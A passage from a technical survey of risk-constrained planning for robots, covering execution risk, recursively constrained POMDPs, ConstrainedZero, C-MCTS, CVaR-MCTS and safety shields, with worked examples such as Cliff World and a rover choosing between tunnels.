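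The measure is also strict for a planner that uses its whole budget, because if its true expected cost is exactly at the limit, its average over 300 runs will be above the limit about half the time. Kurečka and colleagues also use a more lenient test, which a planner passes if its results rule out a true cost more than 0.05 above the limit. Threshold UCT passes this test in every Manhattan configuration and in 94% of the large Avoid maze configurations.

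A margin of 0.05 is reasonable for a game with gold and traps, but in Avoid it means an extra 5% chance of destroying the robot. Apart from zero, the lowest limit in any task was 0.15. These tests show that Threshold UCT balances cost and reward well when costs are common, but not that it could keep to a limit of $10^{-8}$, since it estimates costs from simulated runs, which would rarely include an accident that unlikely.

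Updating whole curves also takes time. On the small Avoid mazes, Threshold UCT completed 324 simulated runs per decision, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP with the same time limit.

### Execution risk

If the limit is on the probability of failure and a failure ends the run, subtracting only the harm suffered doesn't work. A robot that is still moving hasn't failed, so its budget would never shrink. With a limit of 1%, it could take a 1% risk on each of 100 moves and fail in 63% of runs.

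The planner should instead track *execution risk*, the probability that the robot will enter a failure state at some point from now on. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive this quantity for problems in which the planner has only a belief about the state. Let $f(b)$ be the probability that the next action fails under belief $b$, and let $b_o$ be the belief after the robot survives and observes $o$. The rules of probability then give

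$$er(b) = f(b) + \big(1 - f(b)\big)\sum_{o} P(o \mid b, \text{no failure})\; er(b_o)$$

The new belief has to leave out the states in which the robot has failed, or the planner would count the same failure twice. Applying the formula repeatedly gives one minus the probability of surviving every step, which is how *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the risk of a policy.

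The same formula gives the budget for the beliefs that follow. If the current budget is $\Delta$, the next budgets must average no more than

$$\frac{\Delta - f(b)}{1 - f(b)}$$

Suppose a robot has a risk limit of 1% and its first move has a 0.4% risk. If it survives, the risk it can still take is 0.6/0.996, or about 0.60%, on average. Its sensor then reports dry ground in 90% of runs and wet ground in 10%. If even the safest way forward on wet ground has a 2% risk, the wet runs use 0.2 percentage points of that average, which leaves a limit of about 0.45% after a dry report. The robot has to be more careful on dry ground because of the risk it would have had to take on wet ground.

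RAO\*, the algorithm that Santana and colleagues propose, searches forward through the beliefs that each plan could lead to. For beliefs it hasn't explored, it uses a risk estimate that is never too high, and it discards a plan if even this estimate exceeds the limit. It therefore never discards a plan that meets the limit, though *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes that it can keep one that doesn't. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees* adds that if the search stops early, the true risk of the current plan can be much higher than the algorithm's estimate. This is a serious weakness for a robot that has to act by a deadline.

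Santana and colleagues say that RAO\* finds the best deterministic policy, but *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says that it doesn't always do so and gives no bound on how far its policy may be from the best one. In the example of wet and dry ground, the best policy is hard to find because the risk worth taking after one report depends on the risk taken after the other, so a planner can't choose the two actions separately.

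### When a new plan contradicts the old one

A plan is *time consistent* if the rest of it is still best when someone replans from the state reached. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) explains that ordinary planning has this property when there is no limit on the whole run. Adding such a limit can make the plan time inconsistent.

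*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

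The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks there and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that enters A regardless has an expected damage of exactly 5. The best policy within the limit of 5 is therefore to enter A even after the sensor reports rocks. A planner that starts again after that report, with the same limit, will choose B.

Changing plans like this can be worse than following either plan throughout. In a simplified version of the problem, going to A and entering it whatever the sensor reports earns 12, and choosing B from the start earns 10, both with an expected cost of 5. Ho and colleagues tested a planner that replanned after each step, and it earned only 6.12 on average. It went to A planning to enter the tunnel, then turned away if the sensor reported rocks. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online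 Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) traces this kind of mismatch to planners that apply the limit only at the start of each plan and don't account for the limits they will apply when they replan.

A planner can avoid the contradiction by updating the budget correctly. With accurate estimates, Threshold UCT would give the rover a budget of 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of none, so the rover would enter A in both cases, as planned. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) takes a similar approach by planning a sequence of "risk-to-go" thresholds along with the policy.

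But the rover still drives into a tunnel that is probably rocky when it could have taken a safe one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and consider it clearly unsuitable where safety matters. Someone who runs a hundred rovers might disagree, since the average damage is within the limit and the rovers earn more. As with the coin toss between delivery plans, the answer depends on whether the limit is meant for the fleet or for each run. The objection is stronger here than for the coin toss, though, because the rover ignores the sensor's evidence about this particular tunnel.

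### Applying the limit at every step

Ho and colleagues propose that the policy should meet the limit from every belief it could reach, as well as from the first. They call a problem with this requirement a recursively constrained POMDP. The budget $d$ starts at the limit, and after each action the planner subtracts the expected cost under its current belief:

$$d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

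The policy's expected future cost must never exceed $d$. After a report of rocks, the rover's budget is 5 and tunnel A's expected cost is 8, so the rover can't enter A.

When the planner takes a single action rather than randomizing among several, this is the same subtraction as in CC-POMCP, but here it is sound because the recursive rule excludes any action that could lead to a state where the budget is too small. CC-POMCP may choose such an action because its cost is acceptable on average.

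Under this rule, a planner never needs to randomise. Every action in a mix has to meet the limit by itself, so the planner can always take the best of them. In Cliff World with a limit of *p*/2, for example, the robot could no longer toss a coin between the two routes and would have to take the longer one.

The rule is still less strict than a ban on any run that exceeds the limit. It would let a rover with a damage limit of 5 enter a tunnel where it has a 20% chance of hitting rocks and taking 10 units of damage, because the expected damage is only 2.

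Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, an existing planner that applies the limit only at the start. They tested both on the cave problem, a larger problem with three tunnels, a puzzle about avoiding a tiger, and RockSample, in which a rover chooses rocks to examine on a grid. The third column of the table gives the share of CGCP's runs in which the recursive budget fell below zero, which never happened with ARCS.

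| Problem | Reward, CGCP | Runs over budget, CGCP | Reward, ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave (simplified) | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

Ho and colleagues describe the rewards as generally competitive, but ARCS earned over a third less in three of the six problems. Slow search may explain some of that. When they raised the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS still earned only 14.9 on the 5 × 5 grid, against 23.9 for a standard planner without limits. But it matched the standard planner on the 4 × 4 grid and in the three tunnels, so the losses there probably come from the stricter rule.

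Replanning with CGCP was a poor substitute. On the 4 × 4 grid, it reduced the reward from 10.43 to 1.68 and raised the share of runs over budget from 51% to 78%.

ARCS may also never finish, because confirming that a policy always stays within budget can require searching infinitely far ahead. It handles only one kind of cost and works with finite sets of states, actions and observations.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's tree search for continuous problems can be stopped at any time. It removes dangerous actions from the tree and corrects the averages and visit counts that those actions had affected. MOMCTS-SC, by contrast, can keep the costs of moves that it would later forbid. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that their planner made much safer choices than the method they compared it with, even after very few simulated runs. Their safety guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far.

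## Correcting the risk estimate during the search

The risk estimate, the risk budget, and the filter threshold can all change while a planner computes a plan. The threshold is the highest estimated risk at which the planner's filter allows an action. Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 0.6% and only one route with an estimated risk below that, at 0.5%. If further simulation raises the estimate to 0.8%, no route is within the budget. The planner could raise its threshold to 0.8% and take the route anyway, but the route would be no safer and the budget would still be 0.6%.

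Rules for updating the budget, such as those of Threshold UCT, work only as well as the risk estimates they subtract. Some newer planners get these estimates from neural networks trained beforehand, then adjust the estimates or the threshold during the search.

### A network that predicts failure

Moss and colleagues built ConstrainedZero on their earlier planner BetaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. BetaZero's network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and has two outputs, called *heads*. One predicts the total future reward, and the other estimates how promising each action is. ConstrainedZero adds a third head that predicts the probability of failure.

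To train the network, the planner goes through many simulated runs. After each run, it labels every belief along the way with 1 if the robot failed at that point or later, and with 0 otherwise. The network learns to predict these labels, the planner uses the improved network in new runs, and the cycle repeats.

During the search, the planner reads the risk of a new belief off the network instead of simulating the rest of the run. If an action fails immediately with probability $p$ and the network predicts a later failure with probability $p'$, the total is

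$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

Moss and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. The formula doesn't need that assumption if $p'$ is the probability of failing later *given that the robot survives this step*, as in the definition of execution risk. But it can be badly wrong if $p'$ ignores that survival. Suppose the robot has to cross two squares, and a mine is equally likely to be under either one. The robot is certain to hit the mine, but if $p'$ stays at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If the planner updates its belief after a safe first crossing, $p'$ becomes 1 and the formula gives the correct 100%.

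The estimate can also be too high. If a slope has a 50% chance of being icy, and each crossing has a 20% chance of a fall when it is icy and none when it is dry, the average risk per crossing is 10%. Treating 50 crossings as independent gives a 99.5% risk of at least one fall. The true risk is just under 50%, because the slope is either icy for all 50 crossings or dry for all of them.

The planner can also multiply $p'$ by a discount, which understates distant accidents. It then updates the action's estimate $F(b,a)$ as a running mean over its $N(b,a)$ visits:

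$$F(b,a) \leftarrow F(b,a) + \frac{p + \delta(1-p)p' - F(b,a)}{N(b,a)}$$

where $\delta$ is the discount. This mean includes visits in which the search was only exploring. If an action leads to a fork with one safe branch and one that has a 10% risk, and a fifth of the visits took the risky branch, the estimate is 2%. A robot that always took the safe branch would have no risk at all. The estimate falls as the search settles on that branch, but until then a planner with a limit of 1% may reject a perfectly good action.

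### A threshold that moves

A planner could simply refuse any action with an estimate above the target $\Delta_0$. Moss and colleagues worry that a strict target may leave it with no actions, so they give each belief in the tree its own threshold $\Delta(b)$. It starts at $\Delta_0$, and after each visit the planner sets

$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Delta(b) + \eta\,(\mathrm{err} - \Delta_0),\; \min_{a} F(b,a),\; \max_{a} F(b,a)\Big)$$

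Here err is 1 if the latest action's estimate was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. The clip keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates of the actions tried so far, so at least one action always passes. The filter uses the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta_0$, so it can be looser than the target but never stricter.

The update adapts a statistical method by Gibbs and Candès called *adaptive conformal inference*. In this method, a forecaster widens the margin of error each time the outcome falls outside it and narrows the margin slightly each time the outcome falls inside. If the target is a 1% miss rate, one widening is as large as 99 narrowings, so the margin holds steady only when 1% of forecasts miss.

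Moss and colleagues cite a proof that the threshold converges to the target. But the rule itself controls the share of misses. Without the clip, adding up the updates over $T$ visits gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \Delta_0 = \frac{\Delta_{\text{end}} - \Delta_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}$$

The threshold stays roughly between 0 and 1, so the right side shrinks towards zero and the share of misses approaches the target. In ConstrainedZero, however, a miss means that an estimate was above the threshold, not that the robot failed. The forecaster checks the margin against real outcomes, but the planner only compares two of its own figures, so its share of misses can exactly match the target even if all its estimates are ten times too low.

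Convergence is also slow. With Moss and colleagues' step size of $10^{-5}$, the share of misses may take ten million visits to the same belief to come within one percentage point of the target. If the target is 1% and the safest action at some belief has a risk estimate of 5%, the update alone would need about 4,000 misses to allow that action, whereas the clip raises the threshold to 5% at once.

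Whether this breaks the target depends on where in the tree it happens. Deep in the tree, the 5% is included in the risk estimates of earlier actions, so the planner can still avoid the path that leads there. At the root, the robot carries out an action with five times the permitted risk. This may be the best choice available if the robot is already in danger, but the target is then a goal rather than a limit, and the planner should report that the target was missed. ConstrainedZero also starts every decision with the full target, without subtracting the risk the robot has already taken.

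*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* handles the same situation with an algorithm that returns "unresolved" if no policy passes its safety test. That works for planning a schedule in advance, but an aircraft on a collision course still needs an instruction.

### How ConstrainedZero performed

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks:

- In *LightDark*, a robot moves up and down a line and has to stop within one unit of the origin. Its readings of its own position depend on how far it is from a light ten units away. Stopping anywhere else is a failure, and the target failure rate is 1%.
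- In *collision avoidance*, an aircraft changes its vertical speed to avoid another. It fails if the two are within 50 metres of altitude when they meet, and it loses a point for raising an alert or reversing an instruction. The target is again 1%.
- In *carbon storage*, the planner decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground. Any leak is a failure, and the target is 5%.

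The table gives the failure rate and the average reward over 100 runs, for the full planner and for versions with parts removed.

| Version | LightDark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Action head alone | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
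| Reward head alone | 72%, 28.00 | 16%, −0.20 | 38%, 4.27 |
| Failure head alone | 80%, 0.05 | 0%, −1.62 | 0%, 0.00 |

The full planner appeared to meet all three targets, but 100 runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, and no failures with a rate of up to about 3%. In LightDark, the planner also did better than BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward, at every penalty Moss and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000.

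A fixed threshold of 1% led to failure in 66% of LightDark runs, which is strange because it is stricter than a threshold that can loosen. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold doesn't respond to the results of the planner's actions. A simpler reason may be that the planner multiplies each action's score by one if it passes the filter and by zero if it doesn't. When no action passes, every score is zero, and the filter no longer favours the safer actions. A fairer comparison would keep the threshold fixed and take the safest action when none passes, which is roughly what the clip does. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the conformal update adds anything. In LightDark, larger step sizes brought more reward but also more failures.

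Without search, the action head did almost as well as the full planner. In LightDark and carbon storage, the differences are within statistical error, so most of the benefit there came from training, and correcting the estimates during the search added little.

More worryingly, a robot that always took the action for which the failure head predicted the lowest risk failed in 80% of LightDark runs. The predictions were probably misleading because the full planner chose all the later moves in the training runs. The head therefore predicts an action's risk when the full planner takes over afterwards, and the prediction may be far off when a different rule chooses the later moves.

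### A critic trained in a better simulator

ConstrainedZero learns about failure from the model it plans with, so its network learns any mistakes in that model too. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses two simulators instead, a slow, accurate one to train a *safety critic* and a fast, rough one to run the tree search. The critic is a group of neural networks that predict how much cost will follow an action. Eastwood and colleagues similarly separate their risk and process models, but they calculate the risk rather than learn it.

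After each step in the accurate simulator, the critic moves its prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$c + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

which is the cost just incurred plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. The alternative is to add up the actual costs to the end of the run, but a few unlucky runs can then swing the average. Predictions vary less, though an error in one spreads to those before it.

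The critic has to learn where the limit lies, which it can't do well from runs that are all very safe or all very costly. The training planner therefore puts a weight on cost, as CC-POMCP does, and adjusts it after each round until the average cost is just below the limit. The critic trains on the runs from every round, including the high-cost runs produced when the weight is too low and the overly cautious ones produced when it is too high. If the resulting planner still exceeds the limit in the accurate simulator, training continues.

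When the search reaches a new part of the tree, the planner looks up the critic's predictions for each action. If their standard deviation across the networks is above a set value $\sigma_{\max}$, it ignores them. Otherwise it takes their mean $\hat{Q}$ and deletes the action if

$$C_{\text{path}} + \gamma^t \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) > \hat{c}$$

where $C_{\text{path}}$ is the cost along the path so far and $\hat{c}$ is the limit.

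The planner ignores a prediction when the networks disagree by more than $\sigma_{\max}$, so the search *keeps* the actions on which they disagree most. This is odd for a safety check, because disagreement is supposed to reveal states that the critic doesn't know. In one test, with $\sigma_{\max}$ at 0.1, the planner ignored most predictions and went over the cost limit. At 0.5, it used most of them, stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations.

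#### Results against CC-MCP

Parthasarathy and colleagues compare C-MCTS with CC-MCP, their name for Lee and colleagues' CC-POMCP when the planner can observe the state. They use a version of RockSample in which each sensor reading counts as 1 and the discounted total may average at most 1. This limits use of the sensor, and nothing like an accident can happen in the task.

| Grid | Reward, CC-MCP (1,048,576 simulations) | Reward, C-MCTS (1,024 simulations) |
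|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.00 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS also broke the limit in fewer runs than CC-MCP, although its average cost was closer to the limit. CC-MCP was too cautious on average, as Kurečka and colleagues found in Manhattan, but its costs varied so much that some runs still exceeded the limit. Ordinary tree search with the best weight supplied in advance earned about as much reward as C-MCTS but broke the limit many times.

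The large saving in simulations overstates the saving in computation, because the count leaves out the critic's training and the time taken to look up predictions. Parthasarathy and colleagues didn't compare running times, because the two programs were in different languages and theirs wasn't optimised.

#### Results when the model is wrong

A second test uses an 8 × 8 grid where wind blows along the top row and pushes the robot down one square with probability 0.3. The robot must never enter certain unsafe squares. The fast simulator leaves out the wind, and the accurate one sets its probability at 0.25. In 100 runs, C-MCTS always went round by the right-hand side and never entered an unsafe square. CC-MCP sometimes took the windy route because it planned with only the fast simulator.

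This shows the value of estimating risk in a better model, but it shows little about the effect of errors in that model, since a limit of zero forbids the windy route whether the probability is 0.25, 0.3 or 0.01. In a more informative test on RockSample, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic in two simulators that overrated the rover's sensor, one by up to 11.7 percentage points and the other by up to 32.5. The planner violated the cost limit with the larger error, because the critic had learned to rely too much on the sensor, but was safer with the smaller one.

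### Limiting the worst outcomes

C-MCTS limits the average cost. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs. Their parameter $\alpha$ is the share of runs to leave out, so 0.9 means the worst 10%. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, learns nothing beforehand and estimates this figure from the simulated runs. With a single kind of cost, it takes the action with the highest value of

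$$Q(s,a) + \beta_R\, x - \lambda\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(s,a) + \beta_C\, x - B\right), \qquad x = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

$Q$ is the average reward, $B$ the remaining budget, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are constants. The bonus $x$ is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried. It raises both their estimated reward and their estimated cost, whereas Threshold UCT lowers their estimated cost. The weight $\lambda$ grows whenever the estimated risk is above the budget. A dangerous action therefore gets a lower score, but no filter removes it.

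A second version, W-MCTS, adds a margin of $\varepsilon_0 / \big((1-\alpha)\sqrt{N(s)}\big)$ to the estimated risk in case the true cost distribution is somewhat worse than the sampled one. The margin shrinks as the planner visits the state more often.

#### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk of CVaR-MCTS exceeds the limit by no more than $\varepsilon$. There are two conditions. The sampled risk must be within the limit, and every node needs at least this many visits:

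$$N \ge \frac{4}{(1-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of different costs. For the worst 10% of runs, one cost, 95% confidence and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the answer is about 148,000 visits to each node. For the worst 1% it is 14.8 million. Few nodes deep in a search tree would ever get that many.

The guarantee covers only sampling error, not error from a simulator that understates the danger. The search may still fail to find a policy whose sampled risk is within the limit.

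The proof also has a gap because it sets the number of samples equal to the number of steps in a run. In the paper's tests, a driving run has 20 steps no matter how many times the planner simulates it. Using the number of simulated runs instead would fix this part of the proof. But the proof would still treat the samples as independent results of one policy, even though a tree search changes its policy as it learns.

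The guarantee for W-MCTS holds with a probability of at least $1 - 2/T^2 - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$, where $T$ is the number of samples. At $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$ this is negative, so the bound is uninformative. For 95% confidence, $\varepsilon_0$ must be about 1.36. At that value and with $\alpha = 0.9$, a state needs about 18,000 visits before the margin falls to 0.1.

#### The driving tests

In a simple grid with hazards, both versions brought their risk below the limit within 2,000 runs, and ordinary tree search never did. Zhang and colleagues then used a driving simulator with a highway, a roundabout, an intersection and a racetrack. On the highway, W-MCTS had a reward of 0.836 and a risk of 0.236, compared with 0.763 and 0.298 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.414 and 0.695 for ordinary tree search. The three methods ranked in the same order in the other three settings.

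These results don't show that the planners enforce a risk limit. The limit was 0.2 for each of the 20 steps, or 4 in total. If the reported risks are averages per step, no planner met the limit in any setting, but if they are totals, every planner did, including ordinary tree search. The tests also involve hardly any trade-off between reward and cost. Each planner's average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, so a planner that reduced its cost almost automatically raised its reward.

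One of the weaker planners in the comparison, labelled C-MCTS, had a reward of 0.535 and a risk of 0.563 on the highway. It is unclear which planner this was, because Zhang and colleagues credit the safety critic to Lee and colleagues, who don't use one.

### Bounding the error of the estimate

The algorithm in the 2026 paper on Bellman certificates computes an upper bound on the probability that a policy exceeds its cost allowance, rather than relying on a single estimate of risk. It first samples the results of each action in each state many times. It then considers every set of transition probabilities that fits the samples reasonably well, and works backwards from the end of the run using the worst of them. At each step it tracks the state and the remaining allowance, always rounding in the direction that makes the policy look riskier. The same samples are used to check every policy.

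An accident that never occurs in the samples still counts as possible. With 100 combinations of state and action, two possible results for each and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the accident probability is still about 1% after 1,500 accident-free samples per combination. Lowering it to $10^{-8}$ would take about three billion samples per combination.

The main test used a battery in a model of a 14-node power grid, where a policy could let overloads exceed their allowance in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per combination, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A competing method that limited the expected cost returned no policy at any sample size up to 10,000. But the final difference in reward between the two methods was only about 0.2%. None of the other planners described here has run on this problem.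 The algorithm also needs a finite table of states and a separate solver to search the policies, which would be hard to provide for a car in traffic.

### When a learned estimate fails

If no accident occurs in a network's training runs, as in most of the Cliff World searches, every label is zero and the network learns to predict zero risk everywhere.

Even with more data, training does little to get such small probabilities right. For a label $e$ and a prediction $p$, the failure head in ConstrainedZero minimises the average of

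$$-e \ln p - (1-e)\ln(1-p)$$

When the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a prediction of $10^{-4}$ raises this average by about 0.00009, while a prediction of $10^{-8}$ raises it by only 0.000004. Both are wrong by a factor of 100, but training penalizes the overestimate much more. A designer could make accidents more common in the training simulator and correct for this with importance weights. None of the tests of ConstrainedZero, C-MCTS or CVaR-MCTS did this for a rare accident, and the strictest failure target above zero was 1%.

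C-MCTS can correct some underestimates of risk by itself. If the critic misses a danger, the planner runs into it in the accurate simulator, and the critic learns from the outcome. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that this eventually removes the underestimates in every state the planner visits. Their argument holds only if visiting a state reveals its danger. If the chance of slipping off a cliff is one in a million, a planner could visit the top 1,000 times without slipping. Overestimates tend to last longer, because the planner avoids the action and collects no data that would correct them.

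A network also outputs an estimate for states unlike any in its training, and that estimate may be meaningless. ConstrainedZero doesn't check for this, and C-MCTS allows an action when its networks' predictions disagree. Deleting such actions, or adding a few standard deviations to the predicted cost, would be safer but might make the planner far too cautious. With $\sigma_{\max}$ at 0.1, the deletion rule would have removed most of the actions in the RockSample test.

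Agreement between the networks also does not show that they are right. They all train on runs from the same simulator, so they share its mistakes, and their standard deviation can be close to zero even when every prediction is wrong. Parthasarathy and colleagues warn that a simulator in which minority groups are under-represented could lead the critic to estimate costs incorrectly and harm people. Adding more networks would not reveal an error like this, so someone has to compare the predictions with data from outside the simulator.

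## Proving actions safe before they are allowed

A learned risk estimate can be wrong without warning, and the robot will still act on it. A *provable action restriction* permits an action only if it has been proved safe. The planner then doesn't have to estimate how likely an accident is, but it needs a model that includes everything that could happen.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys such restrictions for programs that learn a policy by trial and error. In the survey, the restriction is a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ has been proved safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, perhaps because the proof was too hard to find, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

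Every proof that an action is safe depends on a model, a safety property and a horizon. The model lists what each action can lead to. The safety property says what must never happen, such as landing on a cliff square. The horizon is the number of future steps the proof covers, and a short one can make the proof worthless. The sample code in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) counts only failures within the next 15 steps. Suppose a robot reaches a corridor that ends in a cliff 20 steps later, and it can't stop or turn round inside. Entering the corridor makes a fall certain, but it would count as safe in a proof with a 15-step horizon.

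### How a classical shield works

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one by solving a game in which the system chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the worst outcome the model allows. The system wins if it never enters a failure state. The shield finds every state from which the system can win, and permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in these states.

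The game needs no probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the same kind of shield in terms of the *minimum failure probability*, which makes it easier to compare with a risk limit:

$$F_{\min}(s) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{P}^{\pi}\left[\text{the system ever fails} \mid s\right]$$

This is the risk that remains in state $s$ even if the system acts as safely as possible from then on. In a state where it is zero, the shield permits action $a$ only if

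$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{\min}(s') = 0$$

None of the terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every state the action could lead to also has a minimum of zero.

To find the states with a minimum of zero, a program starts with the set of all states that are not failures. It repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set, until no such states remain.

The shield checks one action at a time, but it keeps the whole run safe. Suppose the robot starts in a state with a minimum risk of zero. At least one action passes the check, because the safest policy must begin with such an action. Any action that passes leads to another state with a minimum risk of zero, where the same is true. Failure states have a minimum risk of one, so the robot never enters them, whichever permitted actions it picks.

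The shield also never interferes with a perfectly safe policy. A blocked action leads with probability $q > 0$ to a state where even the safest policy fails with probability $m > 0$. If a policy has probability $r > 0$ of reaching the point where this action is blocked, and takes the action there, it fails with probability at least $rqm$, so it isn't perfectly safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in each second. Zero to one litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or not. After opening or closing, the valve must stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

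The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds with the valve open could add six litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain three litres. Between these levels, the controller is free to learn how to run the heater on as little energy as possible.

These limits depend on the worst case in the model. If the real pipe never delivered more than one litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that a blocked action would be unsafe in some system that fits the model, which may not be the real one.

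### The shield in Cliff World

Cliff World has fourteen squares that aren't cliff, and from each of them the robot can avoid falling, even if only by ending the run. Each of these squares therefore has a minimum failure probability of zero, so the shield blocks only moves that could land the robot directly on a cliff square.

| Square | Blocked because the robot would walk off | Blocked because it could slip off |
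|---|---|---|
| Start | right | |
| Above the first cliff square | down | right |
| Above the second cliff square | down | left |
| Two above either cliff square | | down |
| Goal | left | |

The only five-move route includes the blocked move to the right. The quickest remaining routes take seven moves, and the best of them on average is the one Eastwood and colleagues' planner found with its separate risk model.

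The shield doesn't require an estimate of the slip probability or a simulation of a slip. It blocks the same moves whether the probability is one half or one in a million, so it handles rare accidents as easily as common ones. However, it would also block the short route at a probability of $10^{-12}$, which is 10,000 times below the limit of $10^{-8}$ in that test.

### When every route carries some risk

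Now suppose that on every move, anywhere on the grid, a gust of wind has a probability of $10^{-12}$ of blowing the robot over the cliff. The seven-move route has a risk of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$, still less than a thousandth of the limit. But any move could end in a fall, so the shield blocks them all. It only lets the robot end the run, which leaves it on the starting square.

If the robot couldn't end the run, no action would keep the minimum failure probability at zero, and the shield would need another rule. The definition that Heck and colleagues use permits any action that doesn't raise this minimum. Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least risky actions when none meets its threshold. Under either rule, the robot could reach the goal only by the safest route. It couldn't take the nine-move route along the top row, even to inspect something useful there, because the two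 extra moves would add $2 \times 10^{-12}$ to the risk.

The shield still allows every perfectly safe policy, but every policy that moves the robot now carries some risk. Heck and colleagues warn that a classical shield may therefore block most actions. This is the strongest support for Eastwood and colleagues' complaint that restricting actions in advance is too conservative.

A designer could make the shield useful again by leaving the gust out of the model. The proven risk would then be zero for a route with a real risk of $7 \times 10^{-12}$. Accepting that risk may be reasonable, but the designer would have done so without recording it. Some newer shields explicitly allow a small risk, and their guarantees are weaker.

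### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce a restriction. *Masking* removes forbidden actions before the planner chooses. *Replacement* lets the planner choose, then replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted action picked at random or by a fixed fail-safe rule. *Projection* replaces a forbidden choice with the closest permitted action.

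Suppose a robot is above the first cliff square, and its policy moves it right with probability 60%, up with probability 30% and left with probability 10%. The shield blocks the move right but allows the robot to move up, move left or end the run.

| Method | Up | Left | End the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Replacement at random | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Replacement with "left" | 30% | 70% | 0% |

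Masking keeps the policy's three-to-one preference for up over left. Random replacement makes the robot give up in a fifth of cases, although it never gave up under the original policy.

Replacement can also leave the robot safe but stuck. Suppose the planner doesn't account for the shield and always chooses the short route. The robot moves up and then right, and the planner selects right again. The shield replaces that move with left. From there the planner still rates the short route as best, so the robot goes back and forth between the same two squares.

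Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the planner supply a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can use the first permitted one. Here that might not help, because the planner estimates that the goal is four moves away from either square the robot could go to. A tree search that masks the blocked moves in its simulated futures as well as in the present detects that the short route is closed before the robot sets off.

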